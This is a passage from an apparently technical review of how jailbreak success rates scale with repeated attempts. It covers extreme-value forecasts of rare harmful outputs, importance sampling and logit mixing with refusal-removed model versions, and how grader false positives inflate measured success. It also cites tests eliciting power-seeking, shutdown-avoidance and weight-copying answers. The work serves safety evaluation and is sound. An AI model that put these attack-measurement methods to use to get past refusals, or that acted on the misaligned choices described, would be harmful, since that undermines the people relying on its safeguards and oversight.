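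This is good evidence that a finite test set caused the bend in his data, but the grader's false positives largely determined where the curve bent, because most of the responses that Granite flagged on the hardest requests were harmless. With the stricter HarmBench grader, the bend lay beyond the 10,000 attempts he made, and he estimated from his model that it was at about 20,000.

Biroli's second claim is that the curve isn't a power law even before the bend. The rising local exponents on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are separate evidence for this. A finite test set can't easily explain the rise, because no single request accounted for more than half of that model's unbroken share at any budget up to 5,000. A left tail thinner than a power law can explain it.

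His experiments don't rule out a true minimum θ under the attacks that Halder and colleagues used. He mostly used random noise that changed with each attempt, whereas they sampled responses to text that an automated search had optimized in advance. That optimization could plausibly make even the hardest requests vulnerable. Repeating their experiment with test sets of different sizes would help settle the question. If the bend kept moving to larger budgets as the test set grew, the test set would be the likely cause. If it stopped moving, that would support a minimum created by the attack, unless the grader's false positives were producing the same floor.

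## Forecasting failures that never occur in the sample

All the forecasts so far start from counts of successes. When every attempt on a request fails, those counts give only an upper bound on θ, so a tester who wants to know more needs other information. A model that refuses a request still assigns some probability to a harmful answer, and a tester with the right access can read that probability without waiting for the answer to appear. A tester with the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can also study an altered version that gives harmful answers more often.

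### Elicitation probabilities

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test on at most 1,000 queries to forecast how a model would behave over tens of thousands of different queries. A query here is one particular prompt, which a tester can send any number of times. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behavior.

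A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A tester can therefore choose a harmful response in advance and calculate its probability in one pass through the model. If the response has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 50%, the whole response has a probability of about one in a million, so finding it by sampling would take about a million attempts.

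The calculation covers only one exact response, and a model can give the same information in many other words. The probability of the chosen response is therefore lower, possibly much lower, than the probability that the model gives some harmful answer. Jones and colleagues tried two other measures. One was the probability of a single key word, given the earlier words of the chosen response. This probability is higher, but it assumes that the attacker can write the start of the model's answer. The other was the share of successes among many sampled responses, which is closest to what a tester wants to know but requires the most computation.

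### Fitting an extreme-value tail

The highest p in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows. Extreme-value theory describes how the largest of many independent values behaves. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is that under fairly general conditions the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three forms, depending on the tail of the original values. Power-law tails lead to the Fréchet form, and many tails with a fixed upper limit lead to the Weibull form. Tails that fall roughly exponentially lead to the Gumbel form, as do the tails of a bell curve.

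With an exponential tail, raising the threshold by a fixed amount always divides the share of queries scoring above it by the same factor. If one query in 100 scores above 5 and one in 1,000 scores above 6, then one in 10,000 scores above 7. The highest score in a set of queries therefore rises by about the same amount each time the set grows tenfold.

Jones and colleagues assume that this holds for the score

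ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. It is −2.63 when p is one in a million, −1.53 when p is 1% and 0.37 when p is 50%. Their forecast has five steps:

1. Draw m queries at random from the kind the model will face, and calculate ψ for each.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share S of all queries that score above each one. For the highest score this is about 1/m, and for the tenth-highest about 10/m.
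3. Fit the straight line log S = aψ + b to these ten points. The slope a is negative.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score that one query in n exceeds: ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back to a probability: pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

(Jones and colleagues print the formula in step 4 with the wrong sign in front of b. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct version.)

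Together, the last two steps make −log pₙ a power of n. Hughes and colleagues fitted the same form to ASR, but here the highest elicitation probability replaces the success rate.

Suppose a tester scores 1,000 queries, and the fitted line puts p at one in a million for the tenth-highest query and one in 10,000 for the highest. Then a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. From the tenth-highest query to the highest, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and each further tenfold increase in n reduces it by a third of its current value.

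| Number of queries | Forecast of the highest p |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

If the model responded once to each of the 1,000 queries, almost certainly none of the responses would be a successful jailbreak. Yet the most dangerous of 100,000 queries is forecast to work about once in 60 tries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

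In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues studied requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse wrote 100,000 different queries about each substance. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models from which Anthropic had trained them. The researchers forecast three quantities and compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows the factor by which a typical forecast was wrong.

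| Quantity | Extreme-value forecast | Bell-curve forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of any success, with one response to each of 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 19 | 330 |

The extreme-value forecast was much better in every row, but a 47-fold error is still large. If the forecast p is one in a million, the true value could easily be one in 20,000, and the number of attempts an attacker needs would be wrong by the same factor. Larger samples helped, and for the highest p the typical error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 queries to 22 with 1,000. The extreme-value forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

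Another experiment tested multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own weights elsewhere, using 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job). Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points for questions where no prompt in the small sample had raised that probability above 50%.

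Jones and colleagues also tested a version that needs no token probabilities. They sent each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 times, or 500 times if fewer than ten queries had produced a success, and used the share of successes as p. Forecasts of the highest p were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 when the highest p in the small sample served as the forecast. But these forecasts were easier because they went from at most 1,000 queries to at most 10,000, and the behavior had already appeared in the sample. A query with no successes has an estimated p of zero and a score of minus infinity, so it can't be included when fitting the line.

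Sampling also makes the top queries look more dangerous than they are, because some of them are at the top by luck. If 1,000 queries each had a success probability of 0.1% and a tester sent each one 100 times, about 95 would succeed at least once, and about five of those would succeed two or more times. The highest estimate would usually be 2%, or 20 times the true value. Sending the top queries again and estimating their success rates from only the new responses would remove this bias.

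Schwarzer and Niekum later tested the method on user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They chose prompts marked as toxic and calculated the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

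They trace the errors to three causes. One is chance. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but by luck it may be a one-in-300 or a one-in-5,000 event. With ten scores, this tends to make the forecast too high. Another cause is that the tail may curve, which makes the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter.

The third cause is a rare kind of query that the sample lacks. Suppose one query in 5,000 uses a trick that works 30% of the time. A sample of 1,000 queries would contain none of these about 82% of the time, while a set of 100,000 would contain about 20. In the worked example, the forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 1.7%. No method can predict such queries from a sample that contains no trace of them. This may explain why the two studies found errors in opposite directions. Jones and colleagues generated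 all their queries about a substance from the same instruction, and real user prompts are more varied.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model until forecasts from small samples match its results on larger ones. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much less likely. Only someone who can train the model can do this.

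### The worst query and repeated attempts

The highest p among many queries and the success rate over many attempts measure different things, and their relationship depends on what varies between the queries.

If an attacker sends the same prompt every time, θ is that prompt's p. A tester who can calculate p can put it into the formula for one request and does not need extreme-value theory.

If the queries are different wordings of one request and the attacker uses a new wording each time, as in the experiment on dangerous substances, θ is the average p over all wordings. The ASR of n attempts on that request is then the chance of at least one success when each of n queries gets one response (the last row of the accuracy table).

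The highest p differs from the average p. In the worked example, if the fitted line describes the whole tail, the average p is about 1.3 in a million, and 100,000 attempts with different wordings would include a success about 12% of the time. An attacker who already knew the best of those wordings, with a p of 1.7%, would have an even chance of success within 41 attempts. The tail forecast is still useful for estimating the average, because about nine-tenths of the average comes from the most effective thousandth of wordings, and a sample of 1,000 would be expected to contain only one of these.

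If the queries are different requests, the tail forecast gives almost no information about ASR at large budgets, because it describes the requests that are easiest to break and ASR at those budgets depends on the hardest ones.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that rewording a harmful request can greatly change p. They had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, with no attempt to trick the target. For one request, the estimated p on Microsoft's Phi-4 was five in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the most effective rewrite. In a test of 100 of the requests, with 100 attempts at each wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the originals and 61% of the most effective rewrites. A p measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide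 to how often an attack that varies the wording will succeed.

Angell and colleagues also used p values from 30% of the rewrites to predict the highest p among the rest. They report good agreement, but they used the observed distribution without extending its tail. This method assigns zero probability to any p above the highest in the sample, however many queries follow.

### Using a version of the model that fails more often

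Angell and colleagues estimated p by importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They sampled responses from an altered version of the target with its refusals weakened, so that harmful responses were common. Each one then counted in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated p = (1/k) × the sum over harmful responses of (probability under the original ÷ probability under the altered version)

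Here k is the total number of responses sampled. If a harmful response has a probability of one in 1,000 under the altered version and one in 10 million under the original, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a success. The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered version can produce every harmful response the original can. But if the two versions write very differently, most weights are close to zero and a few responses with large weights determine the result. Angell and colleagues therefore tuned the altered version to stay close to the original. On five open models, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate a p of about one in 10,000.

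Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a second version of the model, this one with its refusals removed. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, measures how often mixtures of the two models comply and extends the trend to the original. A model turns a set of raw scores, called logits, into the probabilities of the next token. The method mixes the logits at every token:

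mixed logits = α × (original model's logits) + (1 − α) × (second model's logits)

The mixture is the original model at α = 1 and the version without refusals at α = 0. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. Suppose a mixture complies 40% of the time at α = 0.4 and 4% of the time at α = 0.6. Each increase of 0.2 in α then divides the rate by ten, so the forecast for the original model is 0.04%. A hundred attempts at each mixture are enough to see the trend, while the original model would take 2,500 attempts on average to comply once.

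They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with 200 HarmBench requests. They kept the requests that had no successes in 100 attempts and divided them into those that succeeded at least once in 100,000 attempts and those that never did. They then scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen request from the first group than to one from the second.

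The claim of "up to 30 times fewer rollouts" (sampled responses) compares Logit Path Extrapolation with ordinary sampling from the original model at the same AUROC. AUROC measures how well a method ranks requests, and it would be the same if every predicted rate were ten times too high. The result therefore doesn't show that the method estimates θ accurately enough to forecast ASR@N.

The fitting procedure could well make the rates too high. It moves towards the original model one mixture at a time and stops at the first mixture with no successes. The last mixtures in the fit are therefore included partly because they happened to produce successes, which makes the line too flat. The division into groups is also fragile, because one false positive in 100,000 responses could move a request into the first group.

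Pernice and Aranguri note that their method needs a second model in which the behavior is more common, and that the straight-line relationship is an observation that may not hold elsewhere. They found that their method clearly outperformed importance sampling, but they sampled directly from the version without refusals, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues had used. They suggest applying the method to a whole automated attack by measuring how often the attack succeeds against each mixture. This would be especially useful for adaptive attacks, which the formulas for independent attempts don't cover. They have not tested it.

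### Estimates from a model's internal activity

Importance sampling still has to find some examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared it with a method that needs no examples. On very small models, with one to four layers, they estimated how often random text would make a given token the model's top choice. The true probabilities, which they measured with about four billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

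One method, importance sampling, searched for input text that made a given token more likely. The other recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts and recombined the parts in every combination. This turned n records into n² artificial ones, some of which could produce the token even if no real input had. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat ordinary sampling. However, the second method treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be. A single token is also far simpler than a harmful answer.

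In a follow-up paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had scored the methods after an adjustment that used the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depends on how heavily the scoring penalizes overestimates and underestimates. Recombination tended to overestimate, which a safety tester might reasonably prefer. It therefore did well when underestimates were penalized heavily, while Parulekar and Liu's own less biased method often did better when both errors were penalized equally.

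### What each method needs

| Method | What the tester needs | Usable with only an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecast from token probabilities (Jones and colleagues) | Representative queries and the probability of a chosen response | Only if the API gives probabilities for text the tester supplies |
| Extreme-value forecast from sampling (Jones and colleagues) | Representative queries, many responses to each, and some successes | Yes |
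| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights | No |
| Logit Path Extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Full logits from the model and from a version without refusals | No, in practice |
| Recombined internal activity (Wu and Hilton) | The model's weights and a precise description of the inputs | No |

Outsiders send prompts to a hosted model through an API, which often returns only text. A developer can use every method in the table, and may already have a version of the model with less safety training. An outside tester can also use every method on an open model. For a closed model, the sampling version of the extreme-value forecast is usually the only option. Jones and colleagues suggest taking fewer samples by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten.

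Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present another method that needs only prompts and responses. It starts from random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates similar prompts whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach a severity that only one in 1,000 random prompts would produce. They used it to measure excessively long and repetitive responses from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 responses to estimate a probability.

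The method depends on a score that rises gradually, such as the length of a response. Jailbreak graders often give every refusal the same score, so the method could not identify the refusals closest to failure. Its probabilities also apply to prompts built from random tokens, not prompts that users or attackers would send. If a closed model returns only text and refuses every attempt, an outside tester therefore still has little more than the upper bound.

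## How grader errors add up over many attempts

All the estimates and forecasts so far treat the grader's labels as correct. But one false positive is enough to count a request as broken, so at a large budget even a small false positive rate can account for many of the reported jailbreaks.

### Requests that never break

Suppose a model refuses a request on every attempt, and the grader wrongly flags each refusal with probability f, the false positive rate. If the errors are independent, the formula for one request applies with f in place of θ, and the request counts as broken with probability

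1 − (1 − f)^N

| False positive rate (f) | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 99.996% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A worse grader distorts results even at small budgets. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an f of 1% would make 39.5% of unbreakable requests look broken within 50 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) calls this "implicit judge hacking", because an attack that samples many responses benefits from the grader's mistakes even if it isn't designed to exploit them.

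To keep the false share below 1% at 10,000 attempts, f has to be at most about one in a million. By the rule of three, confirming that rate with 95% confidence requires the grader to make no mistakes on about three million unsuccessful responses. That is nearly twice the number of responses in a full run of 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests, and the tester would need to know the true label of all three million.

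Checking a grader on a sample of ordinary size can leave a lot of uncertainty about its errors over many attempts. In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used automated evaluators to measure how often image models match a prompt at least once in 256 tries. To estimate the false positive rate f, they paired prompts with images made for other prompts and counted every pass as a false positive. One evaluator passed one of 3,200 mismatched pairs. At that rate, it would wrongly pass at least one of 256 bad images 7.7% of the time. Another passed none of 2,108, but at the 95% upper bound on its f, that probability would still be 30.5%. Unrelated images are also easy to reject, so the test gives little information about how often evaluators wrongly pass near misses.

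Wang and colleagues also recalculated their results with a stricter rule, which counts a prompt as solved only after two passes. The rule works well while N is much smaller than 1/f. If f is 0.1%, an unbreakable request has a 0.5% chance of getting two or more false flags within 100 attempts, but a 26% chance within 1,000 and a 99.95% chance within 10,000. The rule also leaves out requests with exactly one real success.

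### A floor under the success probability

Most test sets contain some requests that the attack can break. Let t be the share of real successes that the grader flags. A flag can follow either a success that the grader catches or a failure that it mislabels, so for each attempt

chance of a flag = tθ + (1 − θ)f

This equals f + θ(t − f). If the grader flags real successes at a higher rate than failures, the chance of a flag is at least f, however small θ is.

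Suppose f is 0.1% and t is 1. In 10,000 attempts, the grader will flag an average of 11 responses for a request with a θ of one in 10,000, 10.01 for a request with a θ of one in a million, and 10 for an unbreakable request. All three look like requests with a θ of about 0.1%. The grader's errors therefore hide the left tail of the distribution of θ, which determines the true ASR at large budgets.

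When t is 1, an attempt goes unflagged with probability (1 − θ)(1 − f). If f is the same for every request, it follows that

measured unbroken share = true unbroken share × (1 − f)^N

The last factor falls exponentially, so the measured ASR approaches 100% even if half the requests are unbreakable. This factor has the same form as the exponential term that Halder and colleagues attributed to a minimum θ, with f as the minimum. A curve that bends at around 1/f attempts may therefore come from grader errors rather than the attack, as it largely did for Biroli's smaller model.

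The next table applies the formula to an invented test set for a fairly resistant model, in which θ follows a beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 4.

| Attempts per request | True ASR | Measured ASR, f = 0.01% | Measured ASR, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 48.9% | 49.4% | 53.8% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 70.6% | 88.1% |
| 10,000 | 79.5% | 92.5% | 100% |

When f is 0.1%, the error grows from 0.1 percentage points at one attempt to more than 20 percentage points at 10,000 attempts.

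Like any method fitted to a grader's labels, SABER, the method from Feng and colleagues, forecasts flagged responses, whether or not they are real jailbreaks. In the last column of the table, a forecast of 100% for 10,000 attempts would match the success rate the grader reports but exceed the true rate by 20 percentage points. Checking the forecast against held-back attempts wouldn't reveal this error, because the same grader labels those too.

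Some forecasts would be wrong about both flagged successes and actual jailbreaks. False positives add about fN to the curve's local exponent, the steepness that Biroli measured. With an f of 0.1%, the exponent at 100 attempts is 0.29, of which 0.19 comes from the requests and 0.10 from the grader. A power law extended from that point predicts an ASR@10,000 of 88%, which is too low for flagged successes and too high for jailbreaks. A tester who compared this forecast with the measured 100% would probably conclude that it had underestimated the risk.

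The same calculation makes Biroli's finding that the local exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.63 at 300, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the Granite grader, more convincing. The exponent was 0.89 at 3,000 attempts, so if f was the same for every request, it can't have been above about 0.03%. An f that small would have added less than 0.1 to the exponent at 300 attempts, which is too little to explain the rise.

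### Why late successes are more often false

For a given request, the chance that a flagged response is a real success is

tθ / [tθ + (1 − θ)f]

With θ = 0.0001, f = 0.001 and t = 1, this is about 9% at every attempt. Across a whole test set, however, the precision of first flags falls as attempts increase, because easy requests tend to be flagged early and the requests first flagged late mostly have a small θ.

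Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this problem for computer code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write solutions to programming tasks until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much larger set to check whether that solution worked. The more attempts it took to pass the basic tests, the more often the solution was wrong. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for some other models, and they found no clear reason for the difference.

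They also built a simple model of the effect. With their values for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama solves 87% of easy tasks and 13% of hard ones on any given attempt. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. A solution that passes on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, this falls to 58%, and on the third to 42%. It eventually levels off at about 37%, the rate for hard tasks alone.

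In code generation, a grader's false positives limit how accurate a system can become, because the user receives wrong programs that the grader accepted. When a jailbreak tester counts the grader's flags, each false positive instead makes the attack look more successful.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, proved a general version of the result. If f is constant and every success probability is equally likely beforehand, then the later the first pass comes, the more likely it is to be false. They then tested this on maths problems, with up to eight answers to each from Qwen3-8B. An automatic check compared only the final answer with the correct one, so it could pass a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. Three mathematicians reviewed 100 passed answers from each of three groups without knowing which group an answer came from.

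| Attempts needed | False passes, by human review |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be due to chance, but the rise to 49% is probably real. Two language models that reviewed larger samples found the same trend at lower rates. The experiment doesn't establish the cause, though. The checker may also make more mistakes on harder problems, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified by assuming a constant f.

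Jailbreak tests use far larger budgets, where precision can fall much further. For the invented test set above, the calculation gives these results when t is 1:

| Attempt with the first flag | Average θ of requests still unflagged | First flags that are real, f = 0.01% | First flags that are real, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.19% | 95% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.020% | 67% | 17% |
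| 10,000 | 0.0020% | 17% | 2% |

Making the grader ten times more accurate keeps precision at the same level for about ten times as many attempts. Precision measured with one attempt per request would greatly overstate precision at the end of a long run.

A false first flag doesn't mean that the request is unbreakable. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a process which stops at the first accepted answer ends with a correct one. It is the chance that the checker accepts anything within N attempts, multiplied by precision. For a request with θ = 0.0001, f = 0.001 and t = 1, the figures are:

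| Budget | At least one real success | At least one flag | First flag is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 67% | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% | 9.1% |

At 10,000 attempts, a tester who trusts the grader will almost always count the request as broken, although the true chance of a break is 63%. A tester who reviews the first flag by hand and gives up if it is false will count the request as broken only 9% of the time. Hughes and colleagues followed this procedure. To get the correct 63%, the tester has to resume the run after each rejected flag.

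### When errors cluster on certain requests

The independence formula assumes that each unsuccessful response has the same chance of a false flag, whatever happened on earlier attempts. In practice, graders make more errors on some requests than on others. For example, a model may answer a request for a threatening letter with a harmless letter that looks similar, and the grader may wrongly flag such letters every time.

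Suppose f is 1% on one request in ten and zero on the rest, so it averages 0.1%. The table compares the share of unbreakable requests that look broken in this case with the share when f is 0.1% on every request.

| Attempts per request | f = 0.1% on every request | f = 1% on a tenth of requests, zero on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 10% |

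When the grader's errors cluster on certain requests, it wrongly counts fewer requests as broken, for the same reason that variation in θ lowers ASR@N. The average f is therefore not enough to predict how many it will miscount. The effect of a false positive also depends on which request it falls on. It adds almost nothing to ASR at a large budget if the attack breaks that request easily, but adds a whole broken request if the attack can't break it.

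Stroebl and colleagues found that grader errors on coding tasks were strongly clustered, and that a subset of tasks with poor tests largely drove their results. On 70 of 150 tasks in one benchmark and 128 of 321 in another, fewer than 90% of the solutions that passed the basic tests were correct.

Averaging a grader's repeated scores for the same response reduces their variance but leaves any bias unchanged, as *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) explains. In its experiments, going from one evaluation to 16 raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%, and it attributes the diminishing gains partly to biases that evaluations share on harder examples. Taking a majority vote can even make errors more frequent. If a grader wrongly flags a particular response 60% of the time, the majority of three independent runs will flag it about 65% of the time.

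*The Great Pretender* shows how much random variation a jailbreak grader can add. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and grader. With the grader's temperature set to zero, the ten verdicts always agreed and ASR didn't change. The ten-verdict rule also rejects real successes, so the drop in ASR doesn't measure false positives. A grader that recognizes a real success 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. At temperature zero, the grader may repeat the same mistake, so agreement between its verdicts isn't evidence of accuracy.

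### Missed successes

A grader that misses real successes lowers the measured ASR, but extra attempts make up for much of the loss. When θ is small and there are no false positives, the chance of a flag is close to tθ, so a grader that catches 80% of successes has about the same effect as cutting the budget by 20%. In the invented test set, such a grader would lower the measured ASR@10,000 only from 79.5% to 78.6%. Stroebl and colleagues consider missed solutions less of a problem in code, because the system can keep generating until the checker accepts a correct one.

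This reasoning fails if the grader misses every success on a request, for example because it can't read the language of the answers. Then t is zero for that request, and more attempts don't make the grader any more likely to detect a success.

The errors can also cancel at one budget but not at another, so a grader that gives the right success rate for single responses may still be unsuitable for a large budget. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1%, the grader understates the success probability of requests with a θ above about 1% and overstates it for the rest. If the average θ across a test set is about 1%, the measured ASR will be correct at one attempt, but at 10,000 attempts nearly every request will look broken, including the unbreakable ones.

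### Asking the same question 100 times

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment in which the measured success rate at a fixed budget depended heavily on the grader. They sent 50 harmful requests from AdvBench to Llama 2-7B, a small, old open model, and collected 100 responses to each. They didn't reword the requests or add any attack. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models.

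| Method of labelling | Requests counted as broken |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with written scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

In their main benchmark, where the model answered each unaltered request once, all three automated methods had given an ASR of zero.

The keyword method counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent text among the responses, some of it containing words from the request. Such text can pass a keyword check without helping an attacker. Even if this happened rarely, the errors would add up over many attempts. If the check wrongly counted 4% of responses to every request as successes, on average fewer than one of the 50 requests would still be without a false success after 100 attempts. Yet a single round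 of 50 responses, one per request, would have a 13% chance of containing no false successes.

The manual result suggests that many of the successes were real, but the 42% comes from one author's subjective judgment, without a formal labelling procedure. It differs from the language model's 50% by only four requests. With 50 requests, the 95% interval around 50% runs from about 36% to 64%, even if every label is correct.

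The experiment also can't distinguish accumulated errors from disagreement about what counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues didn't report how the rates changed between one and 100 attempts, and they had no independent labels for individual responses to calculate f or t. They used a separate scoring model to select the best candidate from each set of 100, so the three automated methods may not have judged the same responses. They ran the experiment only once, on a single model.

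## Auditing the grader and correcting the success rate

A tester can measure a grader's errors by having people label some of the responses it graded. Labeling only flagged responses measures the grader's precision. Estimating the false positive rate f, or the share t of real successes that the grader flags, also requires labels on unflagged responses. Published audits have used both designs, and some of their results seem to conflict mainly because they measured different things.

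### Audits of flagged and unflagged responses

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four graders on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. Three people had already labelled each response, and by majority verdict about 45% were harmful. One grader was the classifier trained for HarmBench. The others were small general-purpose models, which Gao instructed to judge whether each response complied with the harmful request. (Gao's published results imply the last two columns of the table.)

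| Grader | Precision | Real successes flagged (t) | False positive rate (f) | Share of all responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 0.9% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 0.6% | 3% |

The success rate for the same responses would range from 3% to 53%, depending on the grader. Gao didn't tune the instructions, so different wording might have helped the general-purpose models detect more successes.

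The HarmBench classifier made very different errors in another audit. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) applied eight graders to 1,040 responses from two Llama models under one attack. One of the researchers labelled every response and counted 48 as real successes. The classifier missed 21 of those 48 (44%) and wrongly flagged six of the other 992, an f of 0.6%. In Gao's audit, it missed fewer than 3% of real successes, and f was 16%.

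Part of the difference comes from what each audit counted as harmful. Of the classifier's 16 misses on Llama 3, 14 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news, where people can reasonably disagree about what would cause harm. The mix of responses also differed. A tester therefore can't safely reuse error rates from another audit.

Precision is even harder to carry over to a new set of responses, because it depends on the share of responses that are real successes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six graders on two sets of labelled responses. One set had 400 responses, including refusals. The other had 330 responses, with 73 real successes and no outright refusals. On the second set, the grader from JailbreakBench, another public test set, agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but its precision was only 64.7%.

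The best grader in the comparison was JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers them. Its f was 5.8% on the first set and 3.9% on the second, where its precision was about 87%. With the same error rates, its precision would have been about 19% if only one response in 100 had been a real success. JADES's creators built the first set, which might have favored their grader, but it also did best on the second, which others built.

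A tester can look for both false positives and false negatives by reviewing equal numbers of flagged and unflagged cases. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, did this for two graders. Reviewers checked the record of each agent's actions against a specific, observable sign of success. They agreed with one grader in 98% of cases and with the other in 94%. Every error was a false positive and so fell in the flagged half, which puts the graders' precision at about 96% and 88%.

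If reviewers check 1,000 unflagged responses and find no missed successes, then by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. In a run of 1.59 million attempts, that could be more than 4,700 missed successes. Such an audit can reveal that a grader misses a large share of successes on easy requests, but it can't reveal that a grader misses the few successes on the hardest ones.

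### An audit of flagged responses only

The largest of these audits, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, appeared in March 2026. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. They scored the responses with a grader called StrongREJECT and had only the flagged ones labelled by people, doing 2,370 themselves and hiring labellers for another 4,272. They checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.

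Of the 6,642 responses, people judged 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives these as 78% and 22%, but it appears to have swapped the percentages, because 1,437 is 22% of the total. The paper also reports that each level of its five-point harm scale had fewer responses than the level below it, so the top three levels, which counted as harmful, can't have held 78% of the responses. StrongREJECT's precision in this sample was about 22%.

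The comparison with a coin flip comes from a test of four other graders on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half harmful and half harmless. Average accuracy was between 50% and 60%, and guessing would have given 50%. On unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

These results are consistent with the accuracies of around 90% that Mu found for the better graders, because StrongREJECT had already removed most of the obvious refusals from the sample. The other graders judged only the responses it had flagged. A grader can easily distinguish a refusal from a full answer and still do little better than chance on these harder cases. The audit measures accuracy only on flagged responses, which are the kind that determine ASR at a large budget.

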